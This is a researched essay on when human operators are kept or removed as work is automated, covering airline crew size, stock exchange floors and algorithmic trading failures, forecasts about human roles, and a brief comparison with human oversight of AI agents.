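The task force concluded that the safety records of two- and three-person crews were "statistically indistinguishable", and that a third person on the Super 80 "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It thought that two pilots could potentially fly the Boeing 757 and 767 safely too, subject to the usual tests. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists, but two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures by then, so any benefit from a third person was probably small. ALPA wanted the FAA to test each new aircraft with crews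 of two and of three. The task force rejected this because differences between individual pilots and procedures would hide any effect of crew size. In practice, the union had to prove that a third person improved safety, which nobody had a good way to measure.

Expert opinion did not settle whether crews of two were as safe as crews of three, either. McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots used to crews of three tended to doubt it, while pilots used to crews of two saw no difference.

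ALPA kept its promise, and on 13 August 1981, six weeks after the report, United's pilots ratified a contract that allowed two-person crews on the 737. ALPA now says it accepted two pilots only after rigorous testing proved it safe. Komons, who worked for the agency that ALPA had been attacking, gives more weight to money. He quotes an official of the United pilots' union who said the extra pilot had put them in "a very unfavorable competitive position". The timing supports Komons, since two-person crews had been flying DC-9s for about 15 years before United's pilots agreed to them on the 737.

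### The third seat in the Boeing 767

While the task force was at work, Boeing was building 767s with a flight engineer's station. In August 1981, eleven months before the first delivery, 30 of them were at various stages of production, according to a Harvard Business School case study reproduced in *Boeing 767* (2020). The FAA had just permitted a two-person cockpit, and Boeing had to convert these 30 aircraft. The company planned to refit those it had already built and to introduce the new cockpit on the production line with the 31st, according to a passage from Boeing's website quoted in *FLIGHT ENGINEER*, a thread on a pilots' forum. Some of the 30 were probably too early in production to have a working engineer's panel.

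This was a retention error built into hardware, but Boeing made it reluctantly. Unlike Carty, who had wanted an operator on every telephone call, Boeing had lobbied the FAA for years to allow two pilots in a wide-body aircraft. By the end of 1978, it was planning three different cockpit layouts for the 767. United, the first customer, chose a crew of three to reduce the risk of being first to fly a new type. Boeing's engineers had judged correctly what two pilots could do, but the company may have misjudged how soon regulators, unions and customers would agree.

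The same pressures affected the 757, which Boeing developed alongside the 767. Eastern Air Lines, the 757's launch customer, had agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

One airline, Ansett in Australia, did keep the 767's third cockpit seat. It introduced the aircraft with flight engineers in 1983 after its unions insisted, and Flight International put the cost at A$3.5 million a year. When Ansett finally dropped the position, converting the first aircraft took only about two weeks in early 1998.

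### One pilot in the cruise

In September 1947 a US Air Force C-54 crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, including the take-off and landing. In 1965 a British Trident made the first automatic landing on a scheduled passenger flight. These machines did not replace pilots, who also talk to air traffic control, choose routes around storms, decide whether to divert, and watch the automation. A US rule of 1931 made copilots compulsory on larger airliners, and US airline flights still need at least two pilots.

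Manufacturers have proposed two ways to reduce this number. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Airlines now carry one or two extra pilots on long flights so that the crew can take turns sleeping, and the proposal would let two pilots fly some of those routes. Under *single-pilot operations*, there would be only one pilot for the whole flight.

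There are good arguments for leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. The cruise is normally the quietest part of a flight, and there is usually time to wake a colleague. An aircraft can already make an emergency descent by itself, and Airbus has tested a system that diverts and lands an airliner if the crew cannot. A pilot who has slept properly may also land more safely than one who has half-watched an autopilot for ten hours. Supporters can add that people gave similar warnings about removing the flight engineer, and flying continued to get safer.

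ALPA replies that automation helps pilots but cannot replace them. *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck*, a series in the union's magazine, *Air Line Pilot*, points out that crews notice sounds, smells and vibrations that current technology cannot adequately detect or report. For example, a pilot may notice a faint burning smell before any sensor registers smoke. The union also argues that a second pilot catches the first one's errors, shares the work when several things fail together, and can take over if the first pilot falls ill. In its view, airlines want a smaller crew only to save money. The union would lose members if crews shrank, but its safety argument may still be right.

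Illness is a much stronger argument for keeping a second pilot than it was for keeping a third crew member, according to a rough calculation from the task force's figures. McLucas and colleagues found 10 cases of incapacitation in two-person crews between 1971 and 1980. Two-person jets had flown about 17 million hours by the end of 1980, including some before 1971, so the rate was at least 0.6 cases per million hours, or 0.3 for each pilot. A pilot flying alone would become incapacitated about once in 3 million hours. Regulators generally expect a system failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion hours, so this would be about 300 times too often unless a machine or another pilot could take over.

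If pilots fall ill independently, the chance that both do so in the same hour is about 0.0000003 × 0.0000003, or one in 11 trillion. A third pilot would reduce an already negligible risk. The calculation is crude, because many of the recorded illnesses were probably mild and some causes, such as fumes, can affect everyone in the cockpit. Airlines give pilots different meals to avoid another shared cause, food poisoning. But the calculation shows why the risk of illness might justify keeping a second pilot even though it did not justify keeping a third crew member.

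Forecasts of smaller crews have so far been too early. The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer suggested in 2010 that it could offer a single-pilot airliner between 2020 and 2025. In 2021 Reuters reported that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working towards having a lone pilot during the cruise on A350 flights from 2025, although Cathay had not committed itself. Both dates passed with two pilots still at the controls, so both forecasts were premature-removal errors. In 2022 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) thought that extended minimum-crew operations might begin in 2027.

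EASA then commissioned a study, led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, on whether such flights could be as safe as today's. In 2025 it concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate this with current cockpits. A lone pilot might become incapacitated or fall asleep without anyone noticing, would have nobody to check for mistakes, and would sometimes need to use the toilet. A colleague woken in an emergency would also suffer from *sleep inertia*, the grogginess and poor judgement that follow waking. The study leaves open whether better cockpits could solve these problems. As of December 2026, no major regulator allows a large airliner to cruise with one pilot on duty, and a start in 2027 looks unlikely.

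### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when pilots who mostly monitor an aircraft suddenly have to fly it. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the copilot at the controls only had to keep it roughly level until the airspeed readings returned, which they did within about a minute.

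Instead, the copilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to support it. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but the copilot kept pulling back for most of the descent. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work out what was wrong. The aircraft hit the Atlantic about three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

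The crash of Air France Flight 447 resembles the situation Bainbridge warned about, in which operators must take over just when the task demands more skill than usual. However, French investigators reported in 2012 that the copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, so they may never have had the skill they appeared to have lost. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected it as invalid, and started again when the copilot correctly lowered the nose, so a pilot relying on it would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

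Both sides of the argument about crew size can cite the accident. Two pilots in the cockpit, and later three, failed to save a flyable aircraft, which weakens the claim that an extra person will catch a colleague's error. But with the proposed reduced crew, one pilot would have faced the same confusion alone while the other slept.

### Would the same protections help an AI overseer?

Certification protects pilots because an airline cannot remove one to save money until someone convinces a regulator that the smaller crew can cope, including when equipment fails. The FAA approved the removal of the flight engineer through the same process, but those who wanted the change had to prove their case. No similar requirement applies to most AI agents. Anthropic could make auto mode the default in Claude Code without first proving to a regulator that users no longer needed to approve each action.

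Rare emergencies are as good a reason to keep a person overseeing AI as to keep a pilot, and probably a better one, because AI agents make serious mistakes far more often than airliners crash. But those mistakes can be hard to notice. An autopilot that can't keep flying the plane disconnects and sounds an alarm, while an AI agent that misunderstands a task may carry on and deliver a neat report containing the error. An overseer who waits for an alarm could miss the failures they are there to catch.

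A pilot's illness is dangerous because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air until the pilot recovers. Illness usually matters much less when a person oversees an AI system, because the system can wait. A coding agent, for example, can leave its question on the screen overnight. But the agent does nothing while the person is away, which makes the drawback of a human checkpoint obvious. Where stopping is dangerous, as when an AI system is defending a computer network against an attack, the case for a second overseer looks more like the case for a second pilot.

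Passengers know that the pilots are on board and face the same dangers they do. ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* cites a survey in which nearly 80% of US adults said that remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe. The question was about aircraft controlled from elsewhere, so we can learn little from it about attitudes to one pilot resting during the cruise, but the answers suggest that an airline could lose customers by removing people from the cockpit. By contrast, few people who read a document or use a program know whether anyone approved the AI's work on it, so they cannot easily choose a supplier that keeps a human overseer. A well-publicised disaster might make them start asking.

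Pilots also have a union that can ground an airline. The union kept a third pilot on United's 737s, in a seat with no controls, for 13 years after the FAA had decided that two were enough. Few people who supervise AI agents have that kind of power, and many would not use it if they did. Approving an agent's commands interrupts a programmer's work, so programmers welcome a setting that removes the prompts. Doctors and lawyers who must sign off an AI system's work are in a stronger position, because they have professional bodies to defend the requirement and their fees depend on it.

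## Securities trading: how approval of each trade gave way to automatic limits

Stock exchange floor brokers were even better placed than airline pilots to defend their jobs, because they owned the exchange. At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), they sat on the board, and management could introduce new technology only by persuading them. Yet electronic order books have almost entirely replaced manual trading in US shares, according to Mahoney and Rauterberg's *The Regulation of Trading Markets*. Computer programs now place most orders, and nobody approves each one.

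### How a trade on the floor worked

Keith and Grody describe the steps of a floor trade in *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange*. A customer's order reached a booth at the edge of the floor by telephone or printer, and a broker carried it to the post where members traded that stock. A *specialist*, the member responsible for the stock, waited there with a crowd of other brokers. The broker could trade with someone in the crowd, with the specialist, or against an order that another customer had left with the specialist. An exchange employee who overheard the trade marked it on a card and fed the card into a reader, which sent the price to the ticker.

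Someone therefore had to agree to every trade, and unlike a telephone operator, that person used judgement. A broker with 50,000 shares to sell might mention only 5,000 at first, because buyers who knew the full amount would lower their bids. The specialist helped brokers find buyers and sellers, kept order at the post, and had to buy or sell personally when nobody else would offer a reasonable price. Specialists bought or sold for themselves in less than 20% of the shares traded.

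Chicago's futures exchanges had no specialists. A *future* is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a set date. Traders stood in stepped "pits" and made deals by shouting, hand signals and eye contact. In an interview for *Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie, 2015), one trader recalled relying on "visceral reaction, noise, smell, look on someone's face". Brokers could use their discretion against customers. Many people suspected groups of brokers of steering profitable orders to one another, and in 1989 an undercover FBI operation led to the indictment of 45 traders and a clerk.

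### Black's automated exchange and the NYSE's reply

In the late 1960s the NYSE fell behind on its paperwork, and for the second half of 1968 it closed on Wednesdays to catch up. That year a joint study with IBM recommended moving trading onto computer terminals. According to Mondo Visione's *Déjà vu all over again*, a former brokerage executive's very critical account of the floor, management suppressed the study without showing it to the board. The plan would still have kept the specialists and brokers, who would have made the same decisions from private offices.

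The economist Fischer Black went further in a two-part 1971 article, *Toward a Fully Automated Stock Exchange*. He argued that an exchange could be "embodied in a network of computers", which would make trading much cheaper without making prices less stable or treating small investors unfairly.

The NYSE's defenders replied that its main product was a price that people trusted. Keith and Grody argued that the exchange should therefore be very cautious about changing how members arrived at that price, however inefficient the process looked. In 1980 the exchange's chairman, William Batten, said that its technology respected "the crucial importance of human judgment in making execution decisions". The exchange spent heavily on computers, but mostly to get orders to specialists faster. An economist quoted in the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* remembered that in the early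 1990s specialists "still had to basically press the button".

Other systems also kept people involved in each trade. Gorham (2011), in *The long, promising evolution of screen-based trading*, describes a 1977 NYSE bond system that suggested matches between buyers and sellers, which became binding only after brokers approved a printed copy. In 1982 the Tokyo Stock Exchange adapted a Canadian system that matched orders by computer, but had clerks match them by hand. Gorham attributes this to a wish to preserve jobs.

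Black was soon proved right that an exchange could be automated. The Cincinnati Stock Exchange went fully electronic in 1980, and by 2007 Gorham counted 85 stock exchanges that had done so. But a working system did not guarantee customers. INTEX, an electronic futures exchange that opened in Bermuda in 1984, traded 142 contracts on its first day and never exceeded that daily volume, partly because the Chicago exchanges pressed brokerage firms not to use it.

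The NYSE's trading floor lasted longer than some people had predicted. The Los Angeles Times' *Tough Test for Floor of NYSE* reports that in 2005 a trader there passed round a newspaper article predicting the floor's imminent doom, and pointed out that the article dated from 1974. The exchange was then planning to buy an electronic rival. Its chief executive, John Thain, said this was "absolutely not the end of the floor", but Junius Peake, a finance professor who had earlier been hired to run INTEX, called it "the beginning of the end".

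At the time, the exchange handled about 10% of its volume electronically. By early 2020 it handled about 80% that way, and the number of floor brokers had fallen from about 2,000 a few decades earlier to a few hundred, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). Thain was right that the floor would stay open, but most trading no longer took place there. The 1974 article was a premature-removal error. Batten's confidence that executing a trade needed human judgement was a retention error for most trades.

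### London, Frankfurt and the German bond future

Members could block changes at their own exchange but could not stop customers from trading at another. The clearest example is the contest over futures on the Bund, the German government's ten-year bond. LIFFE, a London exchange where traders shouted orders in pits, introduced the contract in 1988. Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), an electronic exchange founded by German banks, launched an almost identical one in November 1990.

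Most observers expected DTB to fail. Traders prefer a market that already has many traders, because they can find a buyer or seller quickly without moving the price, so an established exchange usually keeps its products. LIFFE kept about two-thirds of the Bund market for years, and its share was still about 70% in the summer of 1997. It then fell to around 30% in March 1998 and 19% in April (Verity, 1998, *Liffe still losing ground to rival*). By the end of 1998, LIFFE had almost no Bund trading left.

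While this was happening, LIFFE was planning to spend £200 million to £300 million on a new trading floor. The CFO's *For crying out loud* reports that a large majority of its members, polled that October, wanted to keep the pits. It also gives their best argument, that customers who needed complicated combinations of contracts had to talk to a person. In May 1998 a LIFFE spokesperson told Verity that no electronic system could replicate pit trading in short-term interest rate futures, where the exchange was still dominant. Seventeen months later, LIFFE (1999) announced that it would trade those futures only on screen. It had planned several months of trading both in the pits and on screen, but customers had moved "faster than expected".

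DTB was cheaper than LIFFE, cut its fees further and gave foreign members free terminals. But Cantillon and Yin (2007), in *How and When Do Markets Tip?*, found that access mattered most. Trading on LIFFE required an office in London. Once European and US regulators allowed it, a firm could trade on DTB from a terminal in its own country. Most of DTB's new members had never belonged to LIFFE, so DTB could win without persuading many London traders that screens were better. Cantillon and Yin could not see individual firms' trades, so they tracked which firms joined each exchange. They described their results as preliminary.

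Like LIFFE, other exchanges expected their trading floors to last. The Chicago Board of Trade opened the world's largest trading floor in February 1997, and the New York Mercantile Exchange was still setting up new floors in Europe in 2005 and 2006. Members of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had voted in 1987 for an electronic system, Globex, on condition that it never competed with the pits during the day. They gave up this protection in stages as European exchanges threatened to take their business. The exchange's parent company closed almost all its futures pits in July 2015, according to Gousgounis and Onur (2016), over the objections of traders who said that some complicated trades still needed the pits.

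### From typed orders to algorithms

Screen trading removed the floor broker, but a person still chose each order and typed it in. MacKenzie writes that every early project to automate exchanges that he knows of assumed this would continue. Reuters, the news and data company that developed Globex with the Merc, built the system on that assumption, so other computer programs originally had no direct way to send it orders. This was another retention error, made by people trying to automate trading.

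The assumption failed because of a contract called the E-Mini, which the Merc introduced in 1997. It was a future on the S&P 500 share index, a fifth the size of the one traders already bought and sold in a pit. Whenever the two prices drifted apart, a trader could buy the cheaper contract, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference. Globex filled orders at the same price in the order they arrived, so the fastest trader got the profit. At least two firms reprogrammed computer-game joysticks because they were quicker than keyboards. Others then wrote programs that read the data meant for the trader's screen and sent back simulated keystrokes.

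Programs soon took over the main jobs of the pit. Some continuously quoted prices at which they would buy and sell, as pit traders had done. Others split a customer's large order into small pieces and timed the sending of each one, which had been the broker's job. The exchange's computer matched the orders. People still designed the strategies and could switch them off, but they no longer chose individual trades.

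A person takes about 250 milliseconds to press a button after seeing a light. In 2012 a company began laying a new cable between New York and Britain that would carry messages 2.6 milliseconds faster in each direction. The human delay is almost 100 times as long as the saving that justified the cable, and reading an order would take longer. If a program sent 1,000 orders a second and a reviewer needed two seconds for each, the firm would need 2,000 reviewers working at once, and every order would arrive two seconds late.

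How much that delay matters depends partly on the exchange's rules. An exchange could collect orders and match them together at intervals. *Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) cites theoretical work suggesting that traders would then compete on price instead of speed. A quarter of a second would matter much less. But a firm sending thousands of orders would still need an impractical number of people to approve them.

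### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a US fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in share prices. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded, and 4,500 after a minute in which 50,000 were traded.

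Other programs bought the contracts, and at about 2:41 they began trying to resell them as fast as they could. Much of this trading was between the programs, but it counted as volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster while prices were collapsing. In findings reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), the regulators warned that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb large orders.

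Share prices fell more than 5% in five minutes. MacKenzie explains that the price swings set off automatic risk limits in some trading programs, and that human supervisors switched off others. In both cases the programs sold what they held and withdrew their orders. For some shares, the only orders left were placeholders at prices nobody had meant to trade at. Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent, and Sotheby's rose from $34 to $99,999.99.

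At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon afterwards, and by 3:00 most were nearly back to where they had started. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The best moment for a person to intervene was before the sale began. The fund manager could have given the order to a broker or set a minimum price. According to the regulators' final report, the same firm had taken more than five hours to make a sale of this size earlier in the year, partly by hand. Someone watching the program could also have paused it in the nine minutes before prices fell sharply. After that, supervisors did intervene, and made things worse. Switching off a program protected the firm that owned it but removed buyers when they were most needed.

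The cause is still partly disputed. MacKenzie considers it unclear why the market could not absorb the sale. US prosecutors later accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. In 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. A 2013 order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened. Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new software on seven of them and missed the eighth.

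The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on. The function was meant to send small orders until it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that made it stop.

From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error and Power Peg. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Knight's engineers could not find the cause, and they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

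Nobody could have approved those trades one by one, but people had more time for several other decisions. A second technician could have checked the installation, but Knight had no written procedure requiring this. Staff had an hour and a half to read the emails before trading began. Once trading began, the best response was to disconnect the servers before looking for the cause. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute of trading, although Knight incurred some of it later, when it sold the shares it had bought by mistake.

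Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. But it had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, so the account grew to billions of dollars.

### Automatic limits

Automatic limits now perform many of the checks that people once made when approving trades. Since 2011 an SEC regulation, the Market Access Rule, has required brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches an exchange. These *pre-trade limits* reject an order that is too large, priced too far from the market, or would put a customer or the firm over a set credit or capital threshold. A broker might, for example, block any order for more than 10,000 shares or at a price more than 5% away from the last trade. People choose these numbers and change them when necessary, and the computer applies them to every order.

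A *circuit breaker* stops trading across a market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, US exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes. They halt it again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. A 7% fall triggered a halt four times in March 2020. After the flash crash, regulators also introduced price bands for individual shares, usually 5% either side of the recent average price for large companies. A sale of Accenture at one cent would now be far outside the band. A *kill switch* cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. Either a person or an automatic threshold can trigger it.

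Traders and risk managers have moved from approving trades to setting standards and watching for trouble. A circuit breaker gives them time to think, which they otherwise lack because trading is so fast. But trading resumes on schedule whether or not anyone has used that time, so a circuit breaker isn't a human checkpoint.

People also have to install and maintain the limits. The Market Access Rule already applied to Knight when the firm failed, and the SEC fined it $12 million for breaking the rule. Firms have a reason to loosen a limit that blocks legitimate trades, but a limit that is too loose may not stop a disaster.

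The same rule covers orders from AI agents, since it applies regardless of what generated the order. However, if an agent misread a news report and bought the wrong company's shares, the order would pass every check as long as its size and price were normal. Limits suit trading because a computer can measure price, size and exposure almost instantly. A company can similarly limit how much a coding agent spends or which files it changes, but it can't use a simple number to check whether the agent's code is secure.

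### The NYSE without its floor

On 23 March 2020 the NYSE closed its trading floor because of COVID-19 and went fully electronic. Its president, Stacey Cunningham, said in Marketplace's *What all-electronic trading means for the New York Stock Exchange* (2020) that computers do not apply judgement quite as people do. Batten had made a similar argument 40 years earlier. With the floor closed, researchers could test this claim.

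The pandemic was disrupting all share trading when the NYSE closed its floor, so comparing the market before and after would not isolate the effect of the closure. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) therefore uses a *difference-in-differences* design, comparing changes in NYSE shares with changes in similar shares on Nasdaq, which had no floor to close. Suppose the *spread*, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, rose from 10 to 16 cents on the NYSE and from 10 to 15 cents on Nasdaq. The shared 5-cent rise would be attributed to the pandemic and the remaining cent to the closure. This works only if spreads in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the closure, which is less certain in a crisis that affected some industries much more than others.

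Spreads on NYSE shares widened relative to the Nasdaq shares. Pricing errors, temporary departures of a share's price from its estimated value, rose by 2 to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). The floor reopened in two stages. Some brokers returned on 26 May, and some designated market makers, the successors to the specialists, returned in June. Brogaard and colleagues compared the two stages and concluded that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

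The market makers kept working remotely while the floor was closed, so the study measures the value of having people together on a floor and of the services that only floor brokers could provide. It does not compare a market run by people with one without people.

Hu and Murphy found the opposite effect in the closing auction, which sets each share's final price of the day and accounts for more than 10% of trading. Ordinary investors had to submit their orders by 3:50 p.m., while floor brokers could enter or change orders until ten seconds before 4:00. The exchange published estimates of the closing price during those last minutes, but the late orders made them unreliable. With the floor closed, orders matched by 3:55 rose from 56% to 84% of the final volume, and the 3:55 price estimate was about 31% closer to the final price. Both improvements disappeared when the floor reopened.

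These results are compatible, because floor brokers might improve prices during the day and still make the closing auction worse. In the auction, the brokers' judgement was less of a problem than their privilege of acting after everyone else had to stop. An exchange could remove that privilege without removing the brokers.

Neither result explains why the NYSE kept its floor. The exchange lost little market share during the closure, according to an industry analysis cited by McCrank (2020), in *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, so few customers seem to have left because of the wider spreads. But Hu and Murphy estimate that floor brokers' late orders earned the exchange an extra $52 million to $101 million in fees in 2018. The NYSE therefore had a financial reason to bring the brokers back even if they made the auction worse. An exchange without that extra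 income might close its floor even if the people there improved prices.

Cboe, which runs an options exchange in Chicago, planned to reopen its trading floor because some customers had been unable to complete their most complicated orders on screen. It was also preparing electronic tools to handle those orders. Its chief executive, Ed Tilly, said the floor would close when customers no longer found it useful.

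## Forecasts about human operators, scored against events

Ed Tilly's forecast that Cboe's trading floor would last until customers stopped finding it useful is almost impossible to prove wrong, because the floor could close next year or last a century. To be scored, a forecast must specify a task, whether people will still do it, and roughly when. Carty's speech and the 1940 warning came close enough to this standard, and they erred in opposite directions. Forecasts from other fields could show whether planners lean towards keeping people, but several of the best-known examples are less clear in the original than in later accounts.

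### Keyboard operators and crewed satellites

In *As We May Think* (1945), Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, expected future computers to run at least 100 times faster than the calculating machines of the day and to take their data from "a roomful of girls armed with simple keyboard punches". Keypunch operators did feed computers into the 1970s. Computers now get most of their data from sensors, networks and other computers, which makes the forecast look like a retention error, but Bush did not say how long the operators would be needed. In the same article he called the work of reading figures and pressing keys "avoidable", because photocells could already read typed numbers. His more general claim that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute" has aged worse.

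Arthur C. Clarke made a clearer error in the same year when he expected radio relays in space to need crews. In a Wireless World article (1945), he proposed relaying radio and television through three space stations, each circling the Earth once a day and so staying above the same place. The stations would have living quarters, and rockets would bring supplies and relief crews. Clarke also expected radio-controlled rockets to broadcast scientific measurements from orbit within a few years, so he did not think every spacecraft needed people. But radio equipment then depended on valves, which were bulky and often failed. *Arthur C. Clarke Still Looking Forward* (Redfern, 2005) quotes his later explanation that he had thought the stations would need teams of engineers on board.

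Clarke was right about the orbit and its use, but the transistor, invented two years after his article, made those engineers unnecessary. Syncom-3, the first geostationary communications satellite, came 19 years after his proposal by NASA's count and had no crew.

The US Air Force wanted people in orbit for their judgement. Its Manned Orbiting Laboratory, approved in 1965, had the secret purpose of photographing Soviet bloc targets with a very large camera. Two astronauts would choose targets, look for gaps in the cloud and point the camera. A few months into development, managers also started work on a version without astronauts, which raised the question of why a crew was needed.

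*The measure of a man*, in The Space Review, describes a 1966 report on what the crew would add. Most of the officers who wrote it came from the programme's own offices. The officers admitted they had begun with the impression that the case for astronauts was weakening. Pointing the camera had originally been the main reason for having a crew, and automatic systems were catching up at it. By the end they found the case stronger than before, but it now relied more on the astronauts' ability to spot unexpected targets and work around faults. They concluded that an uncrewed version would never be as reliable, however many times it flew, and illustrated this with a graph that had no numbers on either axis. They also wrote that the programme would need "a continuously updated rationale supporting the essentiality of man".

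The government cancelled the laboratory three years later. According to NRO's *Declassified Records*, a history from the intelligence agency behind the camera, the programme had spent $1.56 billion without launching a crew. A letter from the Department of Defense (1969) said that "lower cost unmanned spacecraft" could carry out most of the department's essential space missions. The cost of the Vietnam War and overlap with NASA's work also contributed to the cancellation. The officers had therefore misjudged how much the crew was worth to the government. Their forecast about reliability was never tested, because neither version flew.

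### How long people helped at chess

The belief that people would keep an edge in chess had better evidence. In 2005, eight years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, two amateurs using three personal computers won a tournament against grandmasters and powerful machines. Players called such a partnership a "centaur". The human partners compared the programs' suggestions and, where these differed, had the programs search more deeply.

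In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), Work cited the tournament as a model for military planning. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015) reports that he made exceptions for cyberattacks and fast missiles, which leave no time for a person to intervene. Jason Matheny, who then ran the US intelligence agencies' research arm, made the stronger claim in Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015) that a mediocre player with a mediocre program could beat any grandmaster and any top program.

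The advantage of centaurs, teams of humans and chess programs, over programs alone was already in doubt. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the two using games from 2005 to 2008. When he ranked performances by how often the moves matched those of a later program, centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places. When he ranked them by the size of their errors, centaurs did not quite break even. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen reported that some players thought people no longer helped in 90-minute games, though they still did in correspondence chess, where a move might take a day. Cowen's book on the subject had warned that the advantage might soon end.

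Kasparov was more confident. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017), Cowen asked whether a person with several programs was still better than the strongest program alone, and Kasparov replied, "There's no doubt about it." He was probably already wrong about 90-minute games, but he was right about correspondence chess for a few more years. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards describes beating the Russian correspondence champion in a 2017 game with a move that he found himself and that programs initially undervalued. He later won a world championship that began around 2020, but with a score of only plus two, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Strong correspondence events now regularly end without a single win.

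*Gwern about centaurs* estimates that the era of "centaurs", chess teams of humans and computers, lasted "barely a decade". A computer has since taken over the human's last job on these teams, choosing which program to trust. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten chess AIs, switches between them when one gets stuck, and plays better than the strongest one alone.

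J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who helped shape modern computing, also wanted people and computers to think together, but he did not expect the partnership to last. His *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) accepted that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of its work. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would do little serious military problem-solving before 1980, which left about 15 years to use the partnership, but he added that the 15 might be "10 or 500". That range is so wide that hardly any outcome could prove it wrong, but Licklider did not make a retention error.

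### Simon, Hinton and the driverless car

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, made the most quoted forecast in the other direction. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a person could do. His date was badly wrong, since more than 40 years after that deadline no machine can do all the work of a nurse or a plumber. But Simon expected people to stay employed even if machines became that capable, because firms would use machines where they had the greatest advantage over people and leave the rest of the work to humans.

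Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said at a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed. Software matches radiologists at reading some kinds of scan, yet US hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

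The score of a driverless-car forecast depends heavily on whether it predicted that people could use the cars or how much they would use them. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in part of Phoenix in October 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in 2016 that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, but human drivers still provide the great majority of them.

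Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, and the company reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. But a human role that has disappeared can return if a regulator decides that the machine is not ready. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and let it test only with a safety driver on board. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide.

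| Forecast | Date | Human role | Outcome | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard operators feed computers | 1945 | Kept, with no end date | True into the 1970s | None for about 30 years |
| Engineers live on relay stations | 1945 | Kept | First such satellite flew without a crew in 1964 | Total, as the role never existed |
| Crewed spy laboratory stays more reliable than an uncrewed one | 1966 | Kept | Cancelled in 1969 | Three years on the crew's value; reliability never tested |
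| Chess teams beat the best program alone | 2017 | Kept | Doubtful in 90-minute games by 2013; edge in slow games almost gone by 2023 | Probably wrong at once for 90-minute games; a few years for slow ones |
| Machines can do any human work by 1985 | 1965 | Not removed, only matched | Still untrue in 2026 | More than 40 years |
| Radiologists no longer worth training, as AI will be better by 2021 or 2026 | 2016 | Removed | Hospitals still train them | At least five years from the earlier date |
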